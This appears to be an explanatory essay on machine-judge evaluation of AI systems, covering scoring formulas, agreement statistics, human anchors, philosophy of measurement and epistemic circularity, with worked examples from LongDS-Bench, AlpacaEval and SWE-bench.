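# Whether automated evaluation can be trusted without human judgement, and what it means to reproduce a model-graded score

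## What is a model-graded score, and what is a human anchor?

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A simple program can grade questions that have one short answer, but many requests, such as those for an essay, a summary, medical advice or a long data analysis, have no such answer. People can grade this work, but they are slow and expensive, and since 2023 other AI models have done much of the grading. A language model used this way is called a machine judge, or judge for short. It grades a single answer or picks the better of two. A model-graded score is a number that researchers compute from these verdicts. A human anchor is human judgement, made independently of the judge, that someone uses to check or correct the judge's verdicts.

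Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, note that judges can approach human levels of agreement on open-ended text. They also list known faults, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for long answers and for the judge's own writing.

### One score from start to finish

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep track of a data analysis as they carry it out over a long session. The benchmark has 68 tasks with 2,225 questions, and later questions depend on earlier ones. One task is a 36-step market analysis of Netflix. At step 24, the agent must combine the current list of top markets with the scores from step 12, before a penalty was introduced, to isolate the penalty's effect. The agent writes Python code, runs it and returns an answer.

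A judge, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then receives a prompt with the question, the agent's answer, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a set of grading rules. The reference answer comes from code that the benchmark's builders have already run. Under the rubric, numbers must match exactly apart from trailing zeros, unless the reference answer states a tolerance. For example, 22245 matches 22245.00, but 0.12 does not match 0.125. Rankings must be in the right order, except among ties. Wording and layout do not count. If any value the question asked for is wrong or missing, the whole answer counts as wrong. The judge writes out its reasoning, lists any errors and ends with a 1 or a 0.

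The rest is arithmetic. Xu and colleagues average the verdicts within each task and then average the 68 task scores:

S = (1/M) Σᵢ [ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ ]

Here M is the number of tasks, Nᵢ the number of questions in task i, and sᵢⱼ the verdict on question j of that task. The choice of formula matters a little, because one verdict in a ten-question task moves the final score five times as far as one in a fifty-question task. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro came first with 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 (43.50%), Claude-4.6-Sonnet (41.56%) and Kimi-K2.6 (39.72%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also the judge, came last with 31.97%. The order is less certain than the two-decimal scores imply. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, the 95% interval ran from 41.8% to 55.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 36.1% to 50.9% for GPT-5.4.

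### Grading one answer, comparing two

LongDS-Bench grades each answer alone, against a reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main designs for model grading. In single answer grading, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it chooses between two answers to the same question or declares a tie. Reference-guided grading also gives the judge a reference solution, and can be used with either of the other designs.

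Comparing every pair of systems takes 10 comparisons for five systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer on its own requires fewer judgements, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and the scores are more likely than pairwise choices to change if someone replaces the judge model. A reference solution helps most when the answer being graded might mislead the judge. On ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20.

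Before language models were used as judges, there were word-overlap metrics such as BLEU, best known from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. They measure how many words and short phrases a system's text shares with a reference text. This works tolerably well when good answers resemble one another, but it fails on a request for a travel blog post, which many different texts could satisfy. Zheng and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong language model as the grader instead. Their MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. AlpacaEval, also from 2023, has 805 instructions. The judge compares each of a system's answers with one from a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the system's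 answer. This win rate is easy to inflate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for detailed answers instead of brief ones. A statistical correction for length narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%.

Judges have since become common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. Language models did the counting, and they matched human readers 88.9% of the time on whether a paper made such a check. BLEU and ROUGE are also still used. Judges are less common in benchmarks at large. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks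 and found that 17.1% used a judge at least in part, while 81.3% used exact matching.

Evaluations in 2026 often mix these designs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores 220 knowledge-work tasks by having a panel of judges compare the files that different systems produce, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It converts the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. For another test of office work, it combines pass-or-fail checks on whether a system followed its instructions with pairwise comparisons of analysis and presentation. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) describes pairwise comparison with such ratings as central to evaluating generative models.

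Judges are also used outside evaluation, for example to give feedback to a model in training or to label data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item for researchers to state whether their model evaluated the output of other models or annotated ordinary text, since both are called judging.

### Where people come in

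Model-graded scoring depends on people even when nobody reads the answers. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reconstruct the usual workflow, in which users pick the cases and criteria, set up a judge, adjust the model and the prompt, score everything, and report how well the scores track a reference they trust. People make decisions at five points in particular.

Someone has to choose the construct, the quality that the score should measure. In LongDS-Bench it is the ability to keep track of a changing analysis. Someone then writes the rubric. A more lenient team might have accepted 0.12 for 0.125, which would have raised every system's score or left it unchanged. Reference answers also need an author. Xu and colleagues built three tasks by hand and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex convert more public notebooks into tasks on the same pattern. Expert reviewers then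 inspected the results and kept 68 of the 77 tasks. People can also label a sample by giving their own verdicts on some of the answers that the judge has graded. Finally, they can wait to see the outcome, such as whether a forecast came true or whether a summary left out something that the reader turned out to need. LongDS-Bench has labels for a sample but no outcomes of this kind.

Only some of these contributions anchor the score. A person's independent label does, because it can reveal a mistaken verdict, whereas the construct and the rubric only shape the judge's verdicts. Reference answers are a partial anchor. They tie the verdict to something outside the judge, but the judge receives them as part of its prompt and may still misread them. A proof checker, a software test or a later event can serve as a non-human anchor, an independent check that no person has to make case by case. The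 executed code behind the reference answers in LongDS-Bench partly serves as such an anchor, though people had to make sure that the code computed the right thing.

### The reading and the claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring an outcome from indications requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings, and the same indications can support different outcomes under different assumptions. Philosophers disagree about what measurement is, but the distinction is useful whichever theory one prefers.

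A judge's 1 is an indication. Saying that the agent's answer was right is a claim about something other than the judge. It is a larger claim to say that Gemini-3.1-Pro answers about 48% of such questions correctly, and a still larger one to say that it is the best of the five models at long data analyses. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports such claims, and it can fail even when every verdict is right. For example, LongDS-Bench uses questions with checkable numerical answers and avoids requests for charts, so its scores leave out an important part of what analysts do. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls this problem construct underrepresentation, a term from psychological testing.

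Reliability is the consistency of scores across repetitions or raters, whether or not they measure the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from validity by the type of error that affects each. Random error makes the same procedure give different results each time, which reduces reliability. Validity is reduced by systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time and so can't be detected by repeating the procedure.

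In practice, some judges are consistent but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge that responds only to quality should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, yet both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. As Norman and colleagues point out, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

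### Putting a number on agreement

To learn whether the judge's verdicts in LongDS-Bench were right, Xu and colleagues drew 450 of them for an audit, half judged correct and half judged incorrect. Three annotators took 150 cases each. They saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the judge's verdict, and they worked from the same instructions as the judge. The published counts are these:

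| | People: incorrect | People: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Judge: correct | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

(The totals for the judge should both be 225 by the paper's own description. The discrepancy is small and the paper does not explain it.)

Agreement is the share of cases in which judge and person gave the same verdict: (212 + 207) / 450, or 93.1%. It is simple, but two graders who toss coins will also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

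κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if the two graders kept their overall habits but gave their verdicts independently of each other. In the audit, people failed 52% of the answers and the judge failed 49%, so pₑ is 0.52 × 0.49 + 0.48 × 0.51, or almost exactly 0.50. Kappa is then (0.931 − 0.500) / 0.500, about 0.86. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance.

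The two figures can differ by much more. Norman and colleagues report that, on MT-Bench, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance does not seem to explain the whole gap, because with two equally common options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from their agreement figure leaving out the items that people called a tie.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. Suppose the judge and a person each accept 95 answers out of 100 and agree on 92. The agreement expected by chance is already 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the labels in its validation sets are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations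 of Model Responses* (2026), which evaluates chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa because its authors expected skewed labels. It reports values of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three judges against a human consensus. The safest course is to publish the full table of counts, as Xu and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate the statistics they need.

Correlation is the natural measure for marks on a scale and for rankings. It shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, and ranges from −1 to 1. Dubois and colleagues found that the length correction to AlpacaEval raised its rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. A high correlation supports claims about the order of systems but not about the level of their scores, because a judge that gave every system ten points too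 many would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. These are often the figures people most want, because they distinguish a harsh judge from a lenient one. Reading them directly from the columns of the table may be misleading. It would give a sensitivity of 95.8% (207 of 216 good answers passed) and a specificity of 90.6% (212 of 234 bad answers failed), making the judge seem better at recognising good answers than bad ones.

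That reading is wrong because the auditors sampled equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and answers that it had failed. The rows of the table can therefore be read directly. Of the passed answers, 90.4% were right, and of the failed answers, 95.9% were wrong. The columns combine the two groups in the equal proportion that the auditors chose, whereas in the benchmark itself the judge passed between 32% and 48% of answers, depending on the system, and about 41% on average.

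The correction is to weight each pile by its actual share of the answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge would pass 4,100, of which 3,706 would be right at the audit's rate, and fail 5,900, of which 240 would be right. Sensitivity is then 3,706 out of 3,946, or 93.9%, and the same method gives a specificity of 93.5%, so the apparent difference between the two almost disappears. The correction could be much larger on a much harder benchmark. If the judge passed only 5% of answers and the rates within each pile stayed the same, it would pass 452 right answers out of 10,000 and fail another 387 that were also right, a sensitivity of 54%.

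Even the repaired figures are approximate. The auditors also took equal numbers of cases from each of six subject areas, so sports made up a sixth of the cases but only 3 of the 68 tasks. The published table doesn't allow a correction for this. Only one person labelled each case, so labelling mistakes can't be detected. Because the annotators had the same reference answers as the judge, a mistake in a reference answer would have led both to the same wrong label, which would have counted as agreement.

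## Does a machine judge's score mean anything apart from human judgement?

The audit of LongDS-Bench took the annotators' verdicts as the standard and counted the judge wrong wherever it differed from them. This is valid only if people are the right authority on the quality being judged. They plainly are for some qualities, but for others their verdicts are measurements that can be wrong, like the judge's. Philosophers have long debated similar questions about what rulers and thermometers measure, and about whether things are red, funny or right because people find them so.

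### Three accounts of what the number means

The strictest answer comes from operationalism, the American physicist Percy Bridgman's 1927 proposal to define a quantity by the operation that measures it. As Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, this means that a ruler and a timed electromagnetic pulse measure two different quantities, strictly called length-1 and length-2. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both as long as the results agreed within experimental error. On this view, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on LongDS-Bench shows only how DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded its answers with one particular prompt. A different judge would measure a different quantity, even if its builders also called it correctness.

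Operationalism has some appeal for anyone who publishes scores, because it makes them state their procedure and keeps them from claiming more than it shows. Its main defect is that it makes every judge correct by definition. If "good" means whatever this judge passes, the judge can't pass a bad answer. Even a judge that always picked the first of two answers would measure quality perfectly by its own definition, and nobody could object that it had ignored what the answers said. In a milder version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, scientists can improve operational definitions in light of new discoveries. But this concedes that there is something beyond the definition to discover.

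Conventionalists hold that a quantity means more than the procedure for measuring it, and that people have to settle part of its meaning by agreement. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example was the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when it is moved. No experiment could confirm this, because an undetectable force might stretch everything equally, so Reichenbach took it to be a rule that people adopt for using the word "length". Machine grading contains many such rules. For example, LongDS-Bench is strict about rounding, but another team could be more lenient without making a mistake. A community can also agree on a judge, as users of AlpacaEval did when they accepted one judge and one baseline model for everybody.

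Treating a standard as a pure convention doesn't explain how it can improve. Tal argues that conventionalists neglected how much experiments constrain the choice of standard, as when nineteenth-century scientists compared thermometer fluids before settling on air. The length correction to AlpacaEval is similar, because it brought the ranking closer to people's votes. If the old win rate had been the standard simply because everyone used it, the correction would have replaced one convention with another without removing an error.

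Realists say that the property being measured exists independently of what anyone believes about it or how anyone measures it, and that a measurement estimates its value. On this view, "error" has its ordinary meaning, the difference between the estimate and the true value. The view also explains why different methods often agree, since they respond to the same fact. People who call a judge accurate or biased are usually speaking as realists.

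Realism requires a quality for the score to estimate, though, and it is not always clear that one exists. Freiesleben discusses a demanding form of realism from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Research on how models work internally has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben would instead define a capability by its expected relations to other capabilities and to simple tasks, so that a score that fails to correlate as predicted counts against the test.

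A similar doubt applies to the answers that judges grade. "Helpfulness" may be a mix of accuracy, tone and brevity that readers weigh differently. Even where a quality is real, people can check a score only against another measurement, because they can't look up the quality's true value.

The accounts can be combined. In LongDS-Bench, the tolerance is a convention, the match between the agent's number and the computed one is a fact, and the score of 1 is the output of a procedure. This does not yet show how much of the standard depends on people.

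### Do people make an answer good, or detect that it is?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. They disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes an action pious, and Socrates that the gods love it because it is pious already. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright generalised the dispute. Wright writes the point of agreement as a "basic equation":

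x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

Here x is a thing, F a quality and S a suitable person. Both parties can accept the equation but disagree about which side determines the other, which Wright calls the Euthyphro contrast. Colour is the usual example of Euthyphro's direction, and shape of Socrates's. When people with normal sight look carefully at a mailbox in good daylight and judge it red, their judgement helps to determine which things count as red. When they judge it square, they "merely detect" a shape it already has, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-realist views of objectivity*.

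In the LongDS-Bench audit, the judge agreed with the human raters in 93.1% of cases. We can't tell from this agreement whether the judgement of careful, qualified raters makes an answer good or only detects that it is good. The two views differ on the other 6.9% of cases. On the first view, the judge was wrong in all of them, while on the second, the raters may have been wrong in some.

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like red in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Michael Smith's part describes how such theories extend to value, which they analyse as a disposition to take a favourable attitude to something under suitable conditions. Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005) adds that one must be able to specify the conditions independently of the result they are supposed to guarantee, a requirement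 that evaluators can easily break. Defining a good answer as one that raters approve when they judge well is empty if judging well just means approving good answers. A usable definition would specify, for instance, that the raters are licensed doctors who have twenty minutes per answer and don't know which system wrote it.

Creating good conditions for judgement can also change what is being judged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a red chameleon sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour well requires light, but the chameleon turns green when the light goes on. Human evaluation carries the same risk. Someone who would normally skim two chatbot answers and take the shorter one might choose the longer one when asked to compare them carefully and give written reasons. The careful choice may be a better guide to accuracy, but it no longer records what that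 user prefers.

Philosophers also disagree about how far the dependence goes. On one theory, which Johnston explored, redness is the disposition to look red. Johnston objected that this undermines an ordinary explanation. People want to say that a thing looks red because it is red, but on this theory looking red is the disposition at work rather than a separate effect. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) examines this "missing-explanation argument" and its use against Euthyphro and Wright, among others. Pettit prefers a theory on which "red" may name an ordinary physical property, such as a pattern of reflected light, and human responses explain why the word came to name it. Speakers who disagree about a colour discount some of their impressions as distorted, so that they can all refer to the same thing.

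If "helpful" or "well written" works in this way, the words would mean nothing without human readers, but any particular human label could still be wrong. A tired group of annotators, for example, could misjudge which answer was more helpful. This view seems the most plausible for many of the qualities that judges grade.

Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, suggests telling whether a quality depends on human judgement by asking if it could lie beyond human recognition even in principle. It makes no sense to call a situation definitely funny if no human being could ever find it so, whereas many people accept that in some areas of science the best methods might miss the truth. Wright also argues that truth can consist in different things in different areas, as identity does. The identity of a material object arguably depends on continuity through space and time, while that of numbers depends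 on pairing things off one to one. A developer can therefore ask a judge whether an answer is "right" in many subjects, even though the standard depends on people in only some of them.

### Preferences, proofs and medical advice

When a developer wants to know which of two answers users prefer, a machine judge's score is correct only if it matches what those users would choose. The judge may predict their choices very well, but only the users can confirm its predictions. Paid annotators stand in for the product's real users, so a record of what users did with the answer might be better evidence of their preferences than the annotators' ratings, though neither shows that the preferred answer is true.

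At the other extreme, the validity of a proof does not depend on human judgement. A proof is valid if each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so one with a gap in it would be invalid even if every mathematician accepted it. Expert opinion is good evidence of validity, but a machine could in principle provide better evidence.

Medical advice depends partly on facts that doctors can all be mistaken about, such as whether a drug lowers the risk of a stroke. If a machine judge agrees with a panel of physicians, its grades match the profession's current beliefs, which is valuable but doesn't make them right. Patient outcomes provide a check that doesn't rely on human judgement, but it is a weak one for any single answer. Good advice sometimes comes before a bad outcome, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared on different advice. Outcomes can correct a judge only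 across many comparable patients, preferably in a trial that assigns the advice at random.

No trial can settle the part of medical advice that depends on what the patient wants. One patient would accept months of nausea for a small chance of living longer, and another would not. Advice that ignores a patient's preference is worse because the patient has that preference. Even measuring outcomes can require human judgement. Tal describes how hard it is to validate questionnaires on well-being and quality of life, where it is unclear whether to define the construct by the questionnaires that correlate best. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, whom Tal cites, argues that ethical considerations bear on the questionnaires' validity as much as stability does. A score for medical advice therefore needs evidence from experts or outcomes for its factual part, and patients' own judgement of what they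 want from treatment. Experts also disagree, which limits how precisely their judgement can anchor the score.

### What proof checkers and tests can settle

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in it as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, even if the accompanying prose is persuasive. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem relies on, so readers can see whether the author has assumed the difficult part. Once the kernel accepts a proof, no expert has to judge whether the formal argument is valid.

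The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and in its standard mathematical library, dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without producing an error message.

An AI proof from January 2026 shows why the wording needs a human check. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The question is, roughly, whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b at least εn for some small fraction ε, such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b is greater than n + C log n.

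The problem is trivial if read literally. Let a = n. Then a!b! and n!(a + b − n)! both equal n!b!, so one divides the other. The sum a + b exceeds n by b, which is at least εn and so outgrows C log n. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and the proof would be valid. The theorem that the AI system proved also requires a and b to be no greater than (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = n. Only someone who understood what Erdős was after could see that the problem needed such a condition. With the checker, people no longer had to read the whole proof, but they still had the much smaller job of reading its statement and definitions.

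Software tests establish less, because a pass shows only that the code gave the expected results on the inputs chosen for the test. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, uses such tests to grade fixes written by AI agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined whether the projects would want the fixes (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code). Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them.

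The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each system's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

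The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which are conventions in the philosophers' sense and which the tests were never meant to cover. They rejected others because the changes did not fix the original problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fact about how the program behaves. The gap therefore exists partly because the tests don't cover style and project standards, and partly because they don't fully measure whether the code works.

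A failing test result seems to match human judgement better than a passing one. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. That sample is small. The wider study is also limited because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code, and later models may well do better.

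### When the judge answers a different question

A judge can answer its question correctly and still produce a misleading score. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdraws an earlier finding for this reason. In the experiment, three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) plan a trip together. The booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchange no messages, and in another each agent receives the full output of the other two. The original judge, gpt-4o-mini, compared each output with six facts about the trip and flagged every fact the output contradicted. The share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. The earlier analysis called this contamination, meaning one agent's false claim had spread to the others.

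Many of the flagged outputs were only reporting the mistake, however. A planner that writes that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task says Barcelona has mentioned a wrong destination without accepting it. Rodrigues had three judges from three companies relabel 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, they marked whether the output asserted a wrong value, attributed one to another source, asserted the right value or did not address the fact. The change in mentions between the two conditions then splits in two:

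change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

Mentions rose by 0.1996, which roughly reproduced the original result. Attributions rose by 0.2204 and assertions fell by 0.0208 (95% interval −0.0458 to +0.0041), so there was no sign of an increase in asserted false values. In the 50 outputs from planners and advisors who had seen the booking agent's claim, the judges found by majority vote that 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

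The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judges read, and the mistake affected two of the six facts, the destination and its airport. If those two agents reported the mistake every time and never believed it, their reports would inflate the hallucination score by at most 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208. They actually inflated it by 0.204.

Rodrigues could correct the original judge's verdicts because "hallucination" does not simply mean whatever that judge flagged. The correction required people to decide that reporting an error is not a hallucination, but it used no independent human labels. The new verdicts come from machine judges alone, though Rodrigues plans to have a person label 120 of the outputs.

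Further runs in November 2026, with 40 new trials per condition, gave mixed results. Assertions of wrong values fell by 0.0505 when both judges had to agree, but rose by 0.0161 when either judge was enough. Mentions rose under both rules. So there is stronger evidence that the original score mostly counted reports than that no false claims spread. With agents based on another model, Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination.

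### Does training already supply the anchor?

A defender of automated evaluation could reply that a machine judge's scores already reflect human judgement. The model learned from text that people wrote, and developers usually train such models further on people's ratings of answers. On this view, separate human ratings would only repeat what the model has already learned.

This is partly right. Training explains how a judge can grade a travel blog post and why its verdicts often match those of experts. It may also determine what the verdicts are about. On Pettit's account, the impressions people rely on in learning the word "red" determine which property it names, and human ratings might similarly determine which property a judge's use of "helpful" picks out. But someone who has learned colour words well can still misjudge the colour of a jacket under shop lighting. Other people can point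 out that mistake, and finding a judge's mistakes likewise requires someone to compare its verdicts with an independent standard.

Training also passes on unwanted habits, such as a preference for long answers, and it can't make up for a badly chosen question. The judges that relabelled the trip-planning outputs were all trained on human text, yet their labels reproduced the misleading increase when Rodrigues counted every mention. The result changed only when the labels separated assertion from attribution.

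Another problem with the reply is that knowing where a judge's verdicts come from doesn't show that they are right. A ruler whose marks were copied from an accurate standard may since have warped. Similarly, the claim that training has given a judge the standards people would apply to this task has to be tested against people's verdicts on the task or other independent evidence. The claim is most believable for choices between everyday chatbot answers, where the training ratings closely resemble the new cases. It is least believable in a field such as medicine when the experts who wrote the training text shared a mistaken belief, because a judge that learned from them faithfully would repeat the mistake.

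## Can a machine judge vouch for its own reliability?

A judge can't show that it is reliable by confirming its own grades. A developer could have a judge grade a few hundred answers, ask it whether each grade was right, and publish the share it confirmed. This would cost little and need no human labels, but it would rely on the judgement being tested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. His answer would not settle the question, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

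### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The best-known modern example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who in 2000 described a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works well, but she has no evidence that it does and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. Barnett (2013) follows her for ten days in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then reasons that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. She does the same every day, and after ten days without an error she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank.

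Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning in five steps:

(a) The gauge reads "full" on this occasion.
(b) The tank is full on this occasion.
(c) So the gauge's reading is correct on this occasion.
(d) The gauge's reading has been correct on many occasions.
(e) So the gauge is reliable.

Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would have the same perfect record. It is harder to say where she went wrong. She can see the needle, (c) follows from (a) and (b), and inferring reliability from a long run of successes is ordinary induction.

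Vogel blamed reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it. Because Roxanne's gauge works, (b) counts as justified under reliabilism, and so does each later step. Vogel concluded that a theory with this result must be wrong. In 2002, Stewart Cohen extended the objection to every theory that allows people to learn from a source before they know it is reliable. Cohen's own principle is that people can gain knowledge from a source only if they know it is reliable, which rules out (b). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Roxanne must know the gauge is reliable before she uses it, since otherwise she might gain that knowledge at the same time as the knowledge she gets from reading it.

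Barnett also rejects (b), mainly because the later steps are hard to reject. Someone who believes that the tank is full and sees that the gauge reads "full" can't sensibly remain undecided about whether the reading is correct. Ten correct readings would be strong evidence that the gauge is reliable. If it has five possible readings, a gauge that gave random readings would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. So if Roxanne were justified in believing each reading, she would be justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Barnett concludes that she wasn't justified in believing the readings.

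This doesn't mean that she should ignore the gauge. Barnett argues that confidence in an unverified source should equal its expected reliability:

ER = Σ Pr(reliability = r) × r

For example, someone might think it equally likely that a judge is always right and that it is right half the time. Their confidence in a verdict should be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 75%, unless they have some reason to trust one verdict more than its opposite. If both kinds of judge would produce similar-looking verdicts, seeing a thousand more verdicts would not change that figure, and only comparing them with something else could.

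Briesen defends reliabilism by rejecting (e) instead. Roxanne's method leads her to conclude that a gauge is reliable whether or not it works, so the method often produces false conclusions and is unreliable. Jonathan Weisberg also faults the inductive step, which breaks a rule that Weisberg calls "No-Feedback". The weakness of Briesen's defence is that the same reasoning is unreliable when described as "trusting whatever gauge one happens to have" but reliable when described as "trusting this gauge". Briesen replies that reliabilists have to solve this problem anyway.

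These accounts differ somewhat in what they imply for users of a machine judge. On Barnett's view, users shouldn't fully believe any verdict from a judge they have no reason to think reliable. On Briesen's, they may be justified in believing the verdicts, and only the judge's report on itself is worthless. Both views require an independent check of the judge's reliability, just as Roxanne needs a dipstick to check her fuel gauge.

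### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

Reliabilism is right that something can be reliable even if nobody has checked it. A fuel gauge with a sound float and wiring is accurate even if the driver has never tested it. A judge that nobody has audited may still be right 99% of the time, and if so, the people who rely on it will mostly be well served.

William Alston, who named epistemic circularity, argued that if sense perception is in fact reliable, people can use its track record to justify believing so, even though they must use perception to compile the record. But Alston saw that this offers little help in deciding which sources to trust, because the same argument is available for all of them. If gazing into a crystal ball were reliable, people could use its track record to justify trusting it too.

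The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having a good argument from having one that could convince a doubter. A developer using a judge in private may only need the judge to be reliable. Readers of a published score don't know whether the judge is reliable, so the score needs evidence that they could accept while still doubting the judge.

The demand for evidence can also go too far. Ancient sceptics raised what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. Knowing that a source's statements are true requires first knowing that the source is reliable, which in turn requires first knowing that some of its statements are true. A second source can supply those truths, but the same question then arises about that source, and eventually there are no more sources to consult. According to the encyclopedia, no solution is fully satisfactory.

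A check can be useful without being infallible, as long as it tends to fail for different reasons than the thing it checks. Dipsticks and accountants can be wrong, so fallibility alone is not a reason to reject machine judges. A faulty wire in a fuel gauge doesn't change the level on a dipstick, so when the two agree, the likeliest explanation is that both readings are correct.

### A judge that writes its own answer key

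A machine judge can use a method close to Roxanne's, answering the question itself and then grading other answers against its own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how well this works.

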